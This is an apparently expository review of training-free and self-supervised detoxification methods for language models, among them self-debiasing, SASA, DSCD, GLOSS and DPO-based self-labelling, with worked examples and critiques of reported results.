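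Because the method subtracts probabilities, when Bayes' rule would divide them, a word can become much more likely under the inviting prompt and still lose little weight. A word that rises from 0.001 to 0.02 becomes 20 times as likely, yet Δ is only −0.019, and with λ = 10 the word keeps 83% of its weight. Rare insults are therefore hard to suppress at low steering strengths. A word with an ordinary probability of 0.97 can rise by at most 0.03, so with λ = 10 it keeps at least 74% of its weight. This fits an example from Schick and colleagues, in which the prompt broke off in the middle of a death threat and GPT2-XL completed it in exactly the same words with and without self-debiasing at λ = 10.

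The method also penalises harmless words. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the values of Δ over the whole vocabulary add up to zero. Unless the two prompts give identical predictions, some words must have a negative Δ, even in a harmless text such as a recipe. Schick and colleagues acknowledge that the method is often too aggressive with harmless words. Using six descriptions at once makes this more likely, because a negative Δ for any one of them is enough to flag a word.

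### Results on GPT2-XL

Schick and colleagues tested self-debiasing on the challenging prompts, steering against all six attributes at once. GPT2-XL wrote one 20-token continuation for each prompt using beam search, which here kept the three most probable partial texts at each step and extended them in parallel. The results are the percentage of continuations that Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher. They are not comparable with toxic rates measured over 25 continuations per prompt, because each prompt had only one. The last column is perplexity on Wikitext-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

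| GPT2-XL | Toxicity | Profanity | Severe toxicity | Sexually explicit | Identity attack | Threat | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 61.1 | 53.5 | 51.1 | 36.1 | 18.2 | 16.2 | 39.4 | 17.5 |
| λ = 10 | 45.7 | 39.1 | 35.9 | 28.0 | 13.0 | 11.3 | 28.8 | 17.6 |
| λ = 50 | 34.7 | 29.2 | 23.6 | 20.4 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| λ = 100 | 29.5 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 17.8 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 17.6 | 21.4 |

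The mildest setting removed about a quarter of the unwanted text with almost no increase in perplexity. Stronger settings removed less for each point of added perplexity. Raising λ from 10 to 50 lowered the average rate by 8 points and raised perplexity by 1.6, while raising it from 50 to 100 lowered the rate by 3.2 points and raised perplexity by 2.2. At the strongest setting, almost 30% of the continuations still counted as toxic. Perplexity was 22% above the original, although human raters did not find the continuations less fluent.

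Beam search may have contributed to these reductions, because it looks for probable continuations and subtraction works best on words with substantial probability. Ordinary sampling draws words at random, so it will sometimes pick a rare insult whose probability self-debiasing has barely lowered. The reductions may therefore not hold with sampling.

A list of 403 banned words lowered the average rate to 27.2%, slightly better than self-debiasing at λ = 10. But it reduced threats only from 16.2% to 15.4%, compared with 11.3% for self-debiasing. People can make threats with everyday words, and self-debiasing takes the preceding text into account. The list was better against sexually explicit language, which is easier to identify from individual words. Using both lowered the average to 22.2%.

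Schick and colleagues also trained GPT2-XL further on 10,000 documents that Perspective had rated as clean. This was less effective than either alternative, with an average of 32.8% and a perplexity of 18.8. Adding self-debiasing at λ = 10 reduced the average to 25.0% and left perplexity almost unchanged, at 18.9.

The wording of the description mattered here too. Schick and colleagues replaced the six descriptions with eight keywords, such as "rude", "racist" and "violent". With λ = 100, the keywords gave an average of 22.3% and a perplexity of 19.5, both worse than the full descriptions at λ = 50. GPT2-XL evidently made some use of the longer descriptions.

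### Dividing probabilities instead of subtracting them

Most later methods of this type compare probabilities by division, as Bayes' rule suggests. The new probability is proportional to

p × (p / p′)^γ

where γ is the steering strength. *DExperts* uses the same formula when the generator takes the expert's place, except that p′ then comes from a separately trained toxic model. *UniDetox* (2025) notes that a developer has to train such a toxic version for each generator. Prompting the generator avoids that work.

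With γ = 1, the probabilities of "late", "stupid" and "early" in the earlier example become 0.60, 0.11 and 0.29. "Late" is 2.1 times as likely as "early", down from 2.5. Division thus lowers the probability of rare insults that subtraction misses, but it also changes the relative probabilities of harmless words.

This weighting can also promote very unlikely words. Suppose "cordial" has a probability of 0.0001 after "You are" and 0.00001 under the inviting prompt. With γ = 3, its weight rises a thousandfold to 0.1, while the weight of "stupid" falls to about 0.04. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of words, and promoting a few unlikely ones can spoil a sentence. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore adds a plausibility threshold, which rules out words with very low probabilities under the ordinary prompt, whatever their ratio. The paper acknowledges that the threshold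 departs from the Bayesian interpretation but reports that it works well in practice.

*ROSE Doesn't Do That* (2024) applies this kind of contrast to chat models, which usually receive standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the conversation. ROSE runs the model a second time with a "reverse" system prompt designed to bring out harmful answers, and subtracts a multiple of the resulting word scores from the ordinary ones. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of methods for choosing words, classes ROSE as contrastive decoding, the general name for weighing one set of word scores against another.

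The contrast only helps if the model follows the reverse prompt. A well-aligned chat model may refuse. Words like "sorry" and "cannot" then become more likely under the reverse prompt, so the method penalises the opening words of a refusal. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative that compares a safety-promoting prompt with a neutral one and amplifies the difference. This is close to the direct request that Schick and colleagues rejected in 2021, but chat models now follow such instructions much better than GPT-2 did.

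Other researchers have gone back to using a trained toxic model. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) argues that plain contrastive decoding suppresses too many informative words and can produce nonsense. Its method relies on two outside models to improve the contrast. It fine-tunes a small toxic model, suppresses only the words on which that model and the generator differ most, and then uses the classifier Detoxify to help choose among several finished versions.

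There is little evidence on current models. Saglam and Kalogerias compare 14 detoxification methods and list self-debiasing as the only one besides their own that needs no retraining, no gradients during generation and no learned module. But they did not include it in their experiments on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) observes that developers have not widely adopted classifier-free guidance for text generation with large language models. The most detailed toxicity results for a prompt-based contrast are still those for GPT2-XL, so a developer considering the method for a current model would have to repeat the test on that model.

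### DSCD: comparing a model's layers

A method can contrast word probabilities from different layers of the model instead of using a second prompt. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and turns the last layer's representation into word probabilities. A program can apply the same conversion to an earlier layer's representation to get the probabilities the model would have given if it had stopped there. *DSCD* (detoxification with self-constrained decoding; Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to steer the model's output. SASA also uses the model's internal representations, but it trains a classifier on them, while DSCD compares word probabilities.

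The method first looks for a "toxic layer". The program feeds the model a safe and an unsafe text and picks the layer at which their representations differ most. For each new word it then picks a "safety layer", whose word probabilities differ most from those of the toxic layer, and a "hallucination layer", whose probabilities differ most from those of the last layer. If q_T, q_S, q_H and q_E are the probabilities of a word at the toxic, safety, hallucination and last layers, the program computes

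q_B = q_H − q_S + q_T

and makes the new probability proportional to q_E / q_B. It drops any word whose probability at the last layer is less than a tenth of the most likely word's.

Suppose only "stupid" and "late" pass that threshold, with last-layer probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30. If the hallucination, safety and toxic layers give "stupid" probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50, its q_B is 0.55. If they give "late" 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15, its q_B is 0.10. Dividing each last-layer probability by q_B gives ratios of 0.73 and 3, which rescale to probabilities of 0.20 for "stupid" and 0.80 for "late". The formula makes q_B negative for any word to which the safety layer gives a high enough probability, so an implementation needs a further rule for such words.

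The program chooses the safety layer only because its predictions differ from the toxic layer's, and does not check that those predictions are safe. In Llama-2-7b-chat the safety layer was usually near the bottom of the stack, and in Qwen2-7b it was near the top. Locating the toxic layer requires pairs of texts that someone has marked as safe and unsafe, although Dong and colleagues describe DSCD as needing no supervised data. A faster version fixes the toxic layer in advance, at layer 28 of 32 for Llama-2-7b-chat, so it needs the pairs only once per model.

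Most of the tests don't measure toxic continuations. Dong and colleagues used SafeEdit, a set of prompts designed to trick a chat model into giving harmful answers, and counted the share of answers that a RoBERTa classifier labeled safe. DSCD raised the average share over five versions of the test from 57.5% to 65.9% for Llama-2-7b-chat and from 42.1% to 57.9% for Qwen2-7b. The faster version of DSCD reached 62.1% on Llama. DINM, which edits the model's parameters, reached 95.2%, but its answers scored lower on fluency (5.85, against 6.87 for DSCD and 7.33 without steering).

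The gains were smaller with a better grader. Dong and colleagues say that their RoBERTa classifier reacts to particular words rather than to the answer's meaning, so they repeated part of the test with GPT-4o. The share of safe answers then rose only from 42.9% to 45.7% for Llama and from 36.7% to 41.6% for Qwen2. Most of the reported percentages match whole numbers out of 35 or 49, which suggests that each is based on a few dozen answers, so differences of three to five points could easily be due to chance.

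Results on other sets of harmful questions were mixed. With the RoBERTa grader, DSCD raised Mistral-7b's share of safe answers from 72.6% to 85.9% on HarmfulQA but lowered it from 62.4% to 45.5% on DangerousQA. DSCD took between 14% less and 16% more time than the unsteered model, partly because the answers differed in length.

The test closest to ordinary detoxification used a single prompt that breaks off where an obscenity would fit. DSCD cut the average probability of the expected swear word by 48.7% across the models. Qwen2 wrote a harmless continuation instead, but Mistral's continuation did not change.

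## Scoring with the model's internal representations

DSCD converts the representations at several layers into word probabilities and compares those probabilities. SASA skips the conversion and measures how far the generator's representation of the text, with a candidate word added, lies from a fixed boundary between toxic and non-toxic text. This distance is not a likelihood, so a very probable sentence can still lie far on the toxic side.

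### Fitting the boundary

Ko and colleagues passed labelled comments through the generator and kept one representation per comment, taken at its last token. This representation is the list of numbers from which the model computes its scores for the next word. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 entries, so each comment becomes a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

They then assumed that the points of each class form a Gaussian cloud, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, and that the toxic and non-toxic clouds have different centres but the same shape. Let μ₁ be the average representation of the non-toxic comments and μ₂ that of the toxic ones. Let Σ be the shared covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies within a class and which entries vary together. The direction d and the midpoint b of the boundary are

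d = Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) / 2

b = (μ₁ + μ₂) / 2

A text with representation g counts as non-toxic if d · (g − b) is positive and as toxic if it is negative. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

The formulas come from comparing the densities of the two clouds at g. The logarithm of a Gaussian density contains the squared distance from the centre, measured relative to Σ. Because both clouds share Σ, subtracting one logarithm from the other cancels the squared terms in g and leaves 2d · (g − b), so the boundary is flat. Statisticians call this method linear discriminant analysis.

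Suppose a representation had only two entries, with averages of (1, 1) for non-toxic comments and (−1, −1) for toxic ones. Within each class, the first entry has variance 1, the second has variance 4, and the two vary independently. Then d is (1, 0.25) and b is (0, 0). A text at (1, −2) is closer to the toxic average by straight-line distance, but d · (g − b) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the classifier labels it non-toxic. The second entry varies so much within each class that a value of −2 is only weak evidence of toxicity.

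Fitting the boundary takes one run of the generator over the comments, some averaging and a matrix inversion. The direction d has 4,096 weights for a model like Llama-3.1-8B, while RAD's scorer has 124 million parameters. But the boundary works only with the generator that produced the representations, so a developer who changes generators has to run the comments through the new one. RAD's scorer can rate text from any model.

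### From margins to the next word

At each step, SASA first limits the candidates by nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable words until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9. The program adds each candidate w to the text and uses the generator to obtain the new representation g(w). The margin is

m(w) = d · (g(w) − b) / ‖d‖

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. Dividing by it turns the classifier's output into a distance from the boundary.

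SASA doesn't use the margins directly as rewards. It first applies a softmax, which gives each candidate a share s(w) between 0 and 1 that grows with its margin, and the shares add up to 1. If z is the list of the generator's logits, the new probabilities are

softmax(z + βs)

which is RAD's rule with s in place of the separate scorer's rewards.

Take three candidates with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, margins of −1, 0 and 1, and β = 10.

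| Candidate | Original probability | Margin | Share | exp(β × share) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −1 | 0.09 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.24 | 11.6 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.67 | 775 | 0.94 |

The least probable word now has a 94% chance of selection because it is the only one on the non-toxic side.

Subtracting 5 from every margin gives −6, −5 and −4, which puts all three candidates well inside the toxic region but leaves their probabilities unchanged. The subtraction multiplies each exp(m) by exp(−5), and this common factor cancels when the softmax divides by the total. C still has a 94% chance, although the classifier now rates it as clearly toxic, because the rule only compares the candidates with each other.

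The midpoint b also cancels because it adds the same amount to every margin, so only the direction d affects SASA's output. The position of the boundary would matter if a program checked the raw margins and stopped when even the best one was too low. SASA already computes the numbers needed for that check, but the published rule doesn't include it.

Ko and colleagues give two examples of the rule. In the first, an angry prompt ended with "I wish you". The word "die" had a probability of 0.03 and the lowest margin among about 20 candidates, and SASA reduced its probability to 0.003. In the second, five candidates remained after a toxic prompt, including "and" with a probability of 0.58, "which" with 0.31 and "even" with 0.04. SASA raised the probability of "even" to 0.99 and reduced that of "and" to almost zero, so a single step can change how a sentence continues.

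### How many candidates share the softmax

Ko and colleagues define the softmax over the whole vocabulary but say that in practice they change only the candidates that nucleus sampling keeps. They don't specify whether the softmax then covers the whole vocabulary or only those candidates. The shares have to add up to 1, so a larger set leaves less for each word.

In the example with three candidates, steering shifts the odds between C and A by a factor of about 315. Adding 17 more candidates with a margin of 0 reduces the factor to about 3, although neither word's margin changes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words, where all the other words have a margin of 0, the factor would be 1.0007, or practically no steering. A full-vocabulary softmax would also require a representation for every possible next word. It is therefore more plausible that the softmax covers only the candidate set.

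The effect of β in SASA varies from word to word. When the generator gives most of its probability to a few words, nucleus sampling keeps few candidates and the same β steers more strongly than when many words are plausible. RAD doesn't have this property, because its scorer rates each candidate independently of the others.

### The optimality proof

SASA's proof is the same as the one already given for the objective these methods share, with s(w) as the reward. The best p(w) is therefore proportional to p₀(w) × exp(βs(w)). This equals softmax(z + βs), because log p₀(w) is the logit z(w) minus a constant that is the same for all words.

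Ko and colleagues call the reward term of the objective the expected margin, but it is the expected share. The objective therefore rewards a word for being less toxic than the other candidates, which is a weaker requirement than being non-toxic. In their comparison of methods, they list SASA's optimality as known and RAD's as unknown, and note that RAD uses the same formula without a theoretical justification. The proof works for any fixed reward, so it also covers RAD's rule and gives no reason to prefer either method's signal.

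### The labels SASA still needs

*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the SASA paper, does not mention labels in its abstract, but the conference version's abstract says that SASA learns its boundary "from labeled data". The data are 1,999,512 comments from the Jigsaw collection, of which 1,401,758 have a toxicity label of exactly 0. The other 597,754 count as toxic, however low their label.

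This definition is broad. For DExperts, Liu and colleagues appear to have used the same collection, but they counted a comment as toxic only if at least half of the annotators had marked it, which left about 160,000 toxic comments. Most annotators therefore did not consider roughly three-quarters of the comments in SASA's toxic class to be toxic. These comments may help the classifier recognise mild rudeness, but they may also teach it to penalise blunt disagreement.

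SASA doesn't need all two million comments, since Ko and colleagues found that the classifier's accuracy levelled off at around 500,000. This is still far more than the 650 or so comments per class that Liu and colleagues used to train a usable version of DExperts. Part of the reason may be the covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million distinct values for a representation of 4,096 entries. With fewer than about 4,100 comments, the program could not invert the matrix without a correction.

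A program can also compute the direction from preference data, in which people have chosen the better of two responses to the same prompt. For each pair, it subtracts the worse response's representation from the better one's. The direction is the average difference multiplied by the inverse covariance of the differences. Ko and colleagues describe this variant but report no test of it.

SASA's classifier is also trained only on representations from the ends of comments, but SASA mostly uses it to score unfinished sentences, where its margins may be less reliable. By contrast, Deng and Raffel trained RAD's scorer to predict a comment's label after every word.

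### Toxicity on BOLD and AttaQ

Ko and colleagues tested SASA on two more sets of prompts with the base version of Llama-2-7b. BOLD contains openings for studying social bias, such as sentences about actors and actresses. AttaQ contains questions meant to draw harmful answers from a model. The table gives the average maximum toxicity, with the toxic rate in brackets, over 25 continuations per prompt.

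| Llama-2-7b | BOLD, first 1,000 prompts | AttaQ |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.214 (0.030) | 0.468 (0.379) |
| SASA, β = 10 | 0.073 (0.003) | 0.374 (0.232) |
| SASA, β = 100 | 0.035 (0.001) | 0.196 (0.044) |
| SASA, β = 500 | 0.023 (0.000) | 0.142 (0.018) |
| RAD, β = 500 | 0.050 (0.000) | 0.264 (0.085) |

SASA's lowest scores are about half of RAD's on both sets. Equal values of β don't mean equally strong steering, so the last two rows don't show which method is better for the same loss of fluency. On BOLD there was little toxicity to remove, since only 3% of prompts produced a toxic continuation before steering. On AttaQ, a polite answer that explains how to hurt someone could receive a low score, because Perspective rates how abusive the wording is.

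Ko and colleagues also used BOLD to test for gender bias, comparing the prompts about 776 actresses with the first 776 about actors. Without steering, the toxic rate was 0.066 for women and 0.031 for men. SASA reduced both to zero. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.243 to 0.027 for women and from 0.213 to 0.023 for men. The absolute gap shrank from 0.030 to 0.004, but the score for women was still about a sixth higher, roughly the same relative difference as before.

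On the challenging prompts, threats, identity attacks and profanity all fell. At β = 500, Perspective's rate for threats fell from 0.308 to 0.024 and its rate for identity attacks from 0.249 to 0.017. Profanity fell proportionally less, from 0.929 to 0.38. One direction in the model's representations therefore carries information about several kinds of abuse, at least in the forms that Perspective recognises.

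### Toxification reversal

In *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used prompts instead of labelled comments to find a toxic direction. Their method changes the model's internal representations, whereas self-debiasing, which also uses prompts, changes its word probabilities.

The method works inside the attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier words to the current one. The output of a head is a list of numbers called a value vector. For each new word, the program first runs the generator on two versions of the text. One begins with a prefix announcing toxic text and the other with a prefix announcing polite text. For every head, it subtracts the polite version's value vector v⁺ from the toxic version's v⁻ at the last word:

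Δv = v⁻ − v⁺

The program then runs the generator on the original text and pushes each head's value vector the opposite way:

v_new = v − (1 + ‖Δv‖)^0.4 × (1 + max(0, c))^0.6 × Δv

Here c measures how closely v points in the same direction as the head's value vector at the end of the toxic prefix, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. Both factors increase the amount subtracted for heads that seem most involved in toxicity. With ‖Δv‖ = 0.5 and c = 0.3, for example, the program subtracts about 1.38 times Δv. It then rescales the vectors so that their total length in each layer stays the same, which keeps them close to what the next part of the network normally receives. It changes only the last word's vectors, because changing earlier ones would make the continuation fit its context less well.

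Leong and colleagues traced the effect with a prompt about a hand in someone's face that ends "I'm going to". In unsteered GPT-2 Large, the combined probability of 14 violent verbs reached almost 100% at layer 24 of 36 and was still above 20% at the output. With the reversal, it fell to nearly zero at around layer 16. Switching off the changes in the layers below that point made little difference to toxicity, so most of the reduction comes from the changes in the upper half of the network.

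Steering needs two hand-written prefixes but no toxicity labels, classifier or second model. However, Leong and colleagues chose the exponents 0.4 and 0.6 by comparing toxicity and fluency across several settings, which requires a grader. The method can only suppress what the model associates with the prefix, so it misses any kind of abuse that pretraining has not linked to words like "toxic".

Published results conflict on whether the reversal reduces toxicity more than self-debiasing. Leong and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.759 to 0.607 with the reversal and to 0.623 with self-debiasing at its strongest setting. Human judges comparing about 50 pairs of continuations also rated the reversal less toxic in 25.6% of comparisons and self-debiasing less toxic in 10.1%, with ties in the rest. But when Ko and colleagues tested both methods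 on the challenging prompts, the reversal lowered toxicity only from 0.883 to 0.773, while self-debiasing reached 0.380 at its mildest setting. The reversal's perplexity was also higher, at 45.78 compared with 13.77 on Leong and colleagues' toxic prompts. The studies used different prompts, graders and self-debiasing prefixes, but it's unclear which difference reversed the ranking.

### Removing a toxic subspace

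SASA and the reversal both require extra computation for every word. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces GLOSS, which instead edits the model once. GLOSS looks for a small set of directions that carry toxicity in many layers and removes them from the model's parameters. The edited model then generates text as usual, with no scorer or extra runs.

GLOSS passes 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and records the output of each layer's feed-forward network, the part that processes each word's representation separately. It then subtracts the non-toxic output from the toxic one in each pair and extracts candidate directions from each layer using singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation.

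Many of these candidate directions are noise, so the program ranks them. It converts each direction into scores for the words in the vocabulary, as a model does with its last representation, and counts how many of the top-scoring words are on a list of bad words. It keeps the directions whose share of bad words is well above average and combines them into one subspace. In the six models that Duan and colleagues tested, the subspace had between 5 and 14 dimensions, less than half a percent of the total.

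The last step removes this subspace from the feed-forward networks. For one direction v of length 1, it replaces an output x with

x − (v · x) v

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (2, 1), then v · x is 2 and the new output is x − 2v = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. The program builds this subtraction into the weights, so it applies to every text, including harmless ones. The attention heads are unchanged and can still add components along the removed directions.

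Duan and colleagues generated 10 tokens for each of 1,199 challenging prompts and rated the continuations with Detoxify. GLOSS lowered the average score from 0.452 to 0.253 on Qwen3-8B-Base and from 0.427 to 0.245 on Llama-3.1-8B. These averages are not comparable with SASA's scores, which are maxima over 25 continuations. Removing random directions instead left Qwen3-8B-Base at 0.462, which suggests that the choice of directions matters. Having the model check its own output gave Qwen3-8B-Base a slightly lower score than GLOSS did (0.243), but that procedure can regenerate a text up to three times and then refuse to answer.

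The score on Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 0.428 with 50 sentence pairs to 0.326 with 200 and 0.250 with 2,000, which was hardly better than with 500. The 500 pairs contain 1,000 labelled sentences. SASA needs about 500 times as many comments before its accuracy levels off, but GLOSS also needs the word list.

That list affects what GLOSS can find. The strongest directions correspond mostly to swear words and sexual terms, and in Llama-3.1-8B one also includes the ordinary words "male" and "female". A direction for politely worded contempt would probably score low and drop out at the ranking step. Duan and colleagues say that a classifier or a measure of implicit bias could replace the list, but this would bring a separate scorer back into the preparation.

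| Method | Labels behind the signal | Other outside help | What it changes | Grader in its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | About 2 million comments; accuracy levels off near 500,000 | None | Word probabilities at each step | Perspective API |
| Toxification reversal | None | Two written prefixes and a grader to tune the settings | Attention outputs at each step | A classifier trained on Perspective's scores |
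| GLOSS | 500 sentence pairs | A list of bad words | Parameters, once | Detoxify |

### Supervision inherited from alignment training

SASA removed more toxicity from an aligned model than from base Llama-2-7b. On the challenging prompts, average maximum toxicity fell 68% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 0.727 to 0.234, and 51% for base Llama-2-7b, from 0.87 to 0.426. Ko and colleagues conclude that the representations of an aligned model can be more informative about toxicity.

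If they are right, some of SASA's signal comes from the supervision used in alignment training. Ko and colleagues describe Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only as instruction-tuned and aligned. Developers usually train such models on human examples and preferences, often with a reward model. A reward model may therefore have shaped the representations that SASA uses, even though none runs while the model generates text. In that case, a developer using SASA avoids training a reward model because the model's maker has already trained one.

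However, the comparison is weak evidence for this explanation, because the two models differ in generation, size and training data as well as alignment, and Ko and colleagues did not test the base version of Llama 3.1. The results for GPT-2 Large also count against it. SASA lowered that small, older model's average maximum toxicity by 70%, from 0.883 to 0.267, even though the model had no alignment training, but its perplexity more than doubled.

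Alignment could also help without improving the representations. SASA can select only from candidates that are already probable under the generator. An aligned model assigns more probability to civil continuations, so SASA is less likely to have only toxic candidates after an abusive prompt. This advantage would also come from earlier supervision, but through the word probabilities rather than the representations.

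Models represent toxicity before alignment. Duan and colleagues trained linear classifiers on Jigsaw comments using GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, and both were more than 94% accurate. GLOSS also found its toxic directions in base versions of Qwen3. Pretraining on web text is evidently enough to make much explicit abuse linearly separable, and SASA's results on base Llama-2-7b also suggest this.

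Detecting subtler abuse may depend more on alignment. In Zhang and colleagues' test on the mostly implicit hate in ToxiGen, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B did far better than the base version. But that test measured the models' stated verdicts, and a base model may represent a distinction that it can't state. To check whether alignment improves the representation or only the stated verdict, a researcher could fit SASA's boundary to both versions using the same comments, then compare their accuracy on implicit hate before any steering.

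## Training a model on its own toxicity judgments

SASA and self-debiasing recompute their signals for every word. A developer can instead use the model's own judgments to label a set of texts, train the model on them once, and then generate text as usual. The best-developed method of this kind uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model because it computes the reward from the model's own likelihoods.

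### The reward implied by a model's likelihoods

The objective that RAD and SASA share also applies to complete answers. Let p₀(y) be the original probability of an answer y to some prompt and r(y) its reward. Rafailov and colleagues divide the reward by β, so the best model has

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Calculating Z would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is impractical. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

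r(y) = β log [p(y) / p₀(y)] + β log Z

This equation lets a developer start with any trained model and find a reward for which that model is best, the reverse of the usual process of finding the best model for a known reward. The reward is β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability of an answer and the original model's, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The first term, including β, is the implicit reward.

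The usual model of human preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, needs only the difference between two rewards. The constant β log Z therefore cancels, and the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

σ( β log [p(y₁) / p₀(y₁)] − β log [p(y₂) / p₀(y₂)] )

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). DPO adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses nothing, since some model's log ratios match any reward of the Bradley–Terry kind up to a constant for each prompt.

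Suppose training raises the probability of a polite reply from 0.001 to 0.002 and lowers the probability of an insulting reply from 0.004 to 0.001. With β = 1, the implicit rewards are log 2 = 0.69 and log ¼ = −1.39. The difference is 2.08, so the formula predicts that people prefer the polite reply 89% of the time. With β = 0.1, the formula predicts only 55% for the same change in the model, so training would push the probabilities much further apart.

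Before training, p equals p₀, so every ratio is 1 and every implicit reward is zero. The formula therefore gives each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, however abusive one of them is. Everything the model learns about toxicity through DPO comes from the labels, and reversing them would make the model more abusive. Most of the methods below get these labels from the model itself.

### Labels from contrasting prompts

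An early method trained a second model and left the generator unchanged. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leashing the Inner Demons*, gave GPT-2 toxic prompts, collected 130,000 of its continuations and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on them. During generation, the method takes the original model's k most probable next words and favours those to which the toxic copy assigns low probability. With k = 10, average toxicity on 5,000 highly toxic prompts fell from 0.49 to 0.26. The method requires no labelled corpus, but the toxic copy has to run for every word generated, like the anti-expert in DExperts.

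*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) produces training pairs by running the model twice on the same conversation, once with a note describing the reply as harmless and once with a note describing it as harmful. It labels the reply generated with the harmless note as better, without checking either reply. The notes should differ in as few words as possible, because any unrelated difference would also affect the labels.

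RLCD then trains a reward model on the pairs and uses it for reinforcement learning, so it needs no human labels but still needs a separate scorer. With LLaMA-7B, human raters gave RLCD 5.62 for harmlessness, against 3.38 for a method in which the model compares two replies to the same prompt. But in a separate comparison, fine-tuning only on the replies to the harmless notes scored 4.49, against 4.51 for RLCD. At that size, the harmful half of each pair and the reward model therefore added almost nothing to harmlessness.

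Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, dropped the reward model as well. Their method, DLMA, generates pairs with contrasting prompts and then uses likelihoods to estimate how much better one answer is. If p₊ and p₋ are an answer's likelihoods under the safe and the unsafe prompt, a₁ is the answer written under the safe prompt and a₂ the one written under the unsafe prompt, the score is

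R = log [p₊(a₁) / p₋(a₁)] − log [p₊(a₂) / p₋(a₂)]

If a₁ is four times as likely under the safe prompt and a₂ is eight times as likely under the unsafe one, R is log 4 + log 8, or about 3.5. R applies to whole answers the kind of contrast that self-debiasing makes for single words. DLMA then uses DPO but requires a gap between the two answers' implicit rewards. The required gap grows with R, up to a limit.

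On pairs of answers that each model had generated itself, the sign of R agreed with GPT-4's preference 77.4% of the time for Llama-2-7B and 81.6% for Llama-2-13B. When the same models were asked to state which answer was better, they agreed with GPT-4 only about 56% of the time. On answers from an existing dataset, R did little better than chance, at about 54% for both models.

This is statistically expected, because a text sampled under one prompt is on average more likely under that prompt than under another, whatever the two prompts request. R therefore tends to be positive on DLMA's own pairs even when the answers are equally harmful, and much of the agreement may only reflect how often the safe prompt produced the better answer. The size of R is still somewhat informative. On one set of questions, GPT-4 preferred the safe prompt's answer in 35% of pairs with R between 0 and 10, and in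 80% of pairs with R above 30.

The training worked despite this weakness, so a score that can't be used to judge other people's text may still be good enough to label a model's own. On the same questions, GPT-4 preferred the DLMA version of Llama-2-7B to the untrained one in 55% of comparisons and the untrained one in 8%. Against a version that Liu and colleagues had trained with DPO on human preferences, DLMA won 45% of comparisons and lost 34%.

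### Self-Reflective Detoxification

Zhang and colleagues take their labels from the model's stated toxicity judgments. Their framework, Self-Reflective Detoxification (SRD), has four steps, and the same model generates and judges all the text.

1. The program builds a signal list. The model continues 8,000 prompts from ToxiGen and then picks out the toxic expressions in its own continuations. The program counts the words in these expressions and keeps the most frequent, usually 50. The top five for Llama-3.1-8B were "lazy", "stupid", "threat", "hate" and "terrible".
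2. The model writes new continuations, and the program compares each new word with the list. If the word is on it, the program asks the model whether the text so far is toxic and accepts only "Yes" or "No". This semantic check resembles self-diagnosis, except that it uses the model's written answer and not the probabilities behind it.
3. After a "Yes", the model rewrites the text to be respectful while keeping its core meaning. It then continues from the rewritten version, so one prompt can produce several rewrites.
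4. The program stores each toxic text with its rewrite and trains the model on these pairs with DPO, treating the rewrite as the better answer.

The list saves computation because most words don't trigger a check. But the model can't learn from abuse that contains no listed word, because that text is never checked. From 6,000 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced 1,383 pairs with a list of 5 words, 7,520 with 50 and 11,423 with 100, so even the 50-word list skipped a lot of text that the model would have flagged. Some lists include "not", because the models had marked whole phrases such as "are not capable of being civilized". Words like this help catch abuse that contains no slurs, but they also trigger many checks on harmless sentences.

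SRD needs no new labels, but people wrote its prompts. The rewriting prompt includes three examples. In one, a complaint about lazy students becomes a remark that they may benefit from more motivation. The prompt also includes instructions to keep the core message and avoid stereotypes, but the model can't do both when the core message is a stereotype. If it kept the claim in politer words, that rewrite would enter the training data as the better answer.

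### How accurate the model's verdicts are

Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on 10,000 texts from ToxiGen. Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.734 without instruction tuning and 0.995 with it. Each model answered only 1 for toxic or 0 for harmless, so the AUC equals the average of its accuracy on toxic texts and its accuracy on harmless texts. Both versions of Llama-3.1-8B identified every toxic text, so the difference in AUC comes entirely from the share of harmless texts labeled toxic, which was 53% without instruction tuning and 1.1% with it.

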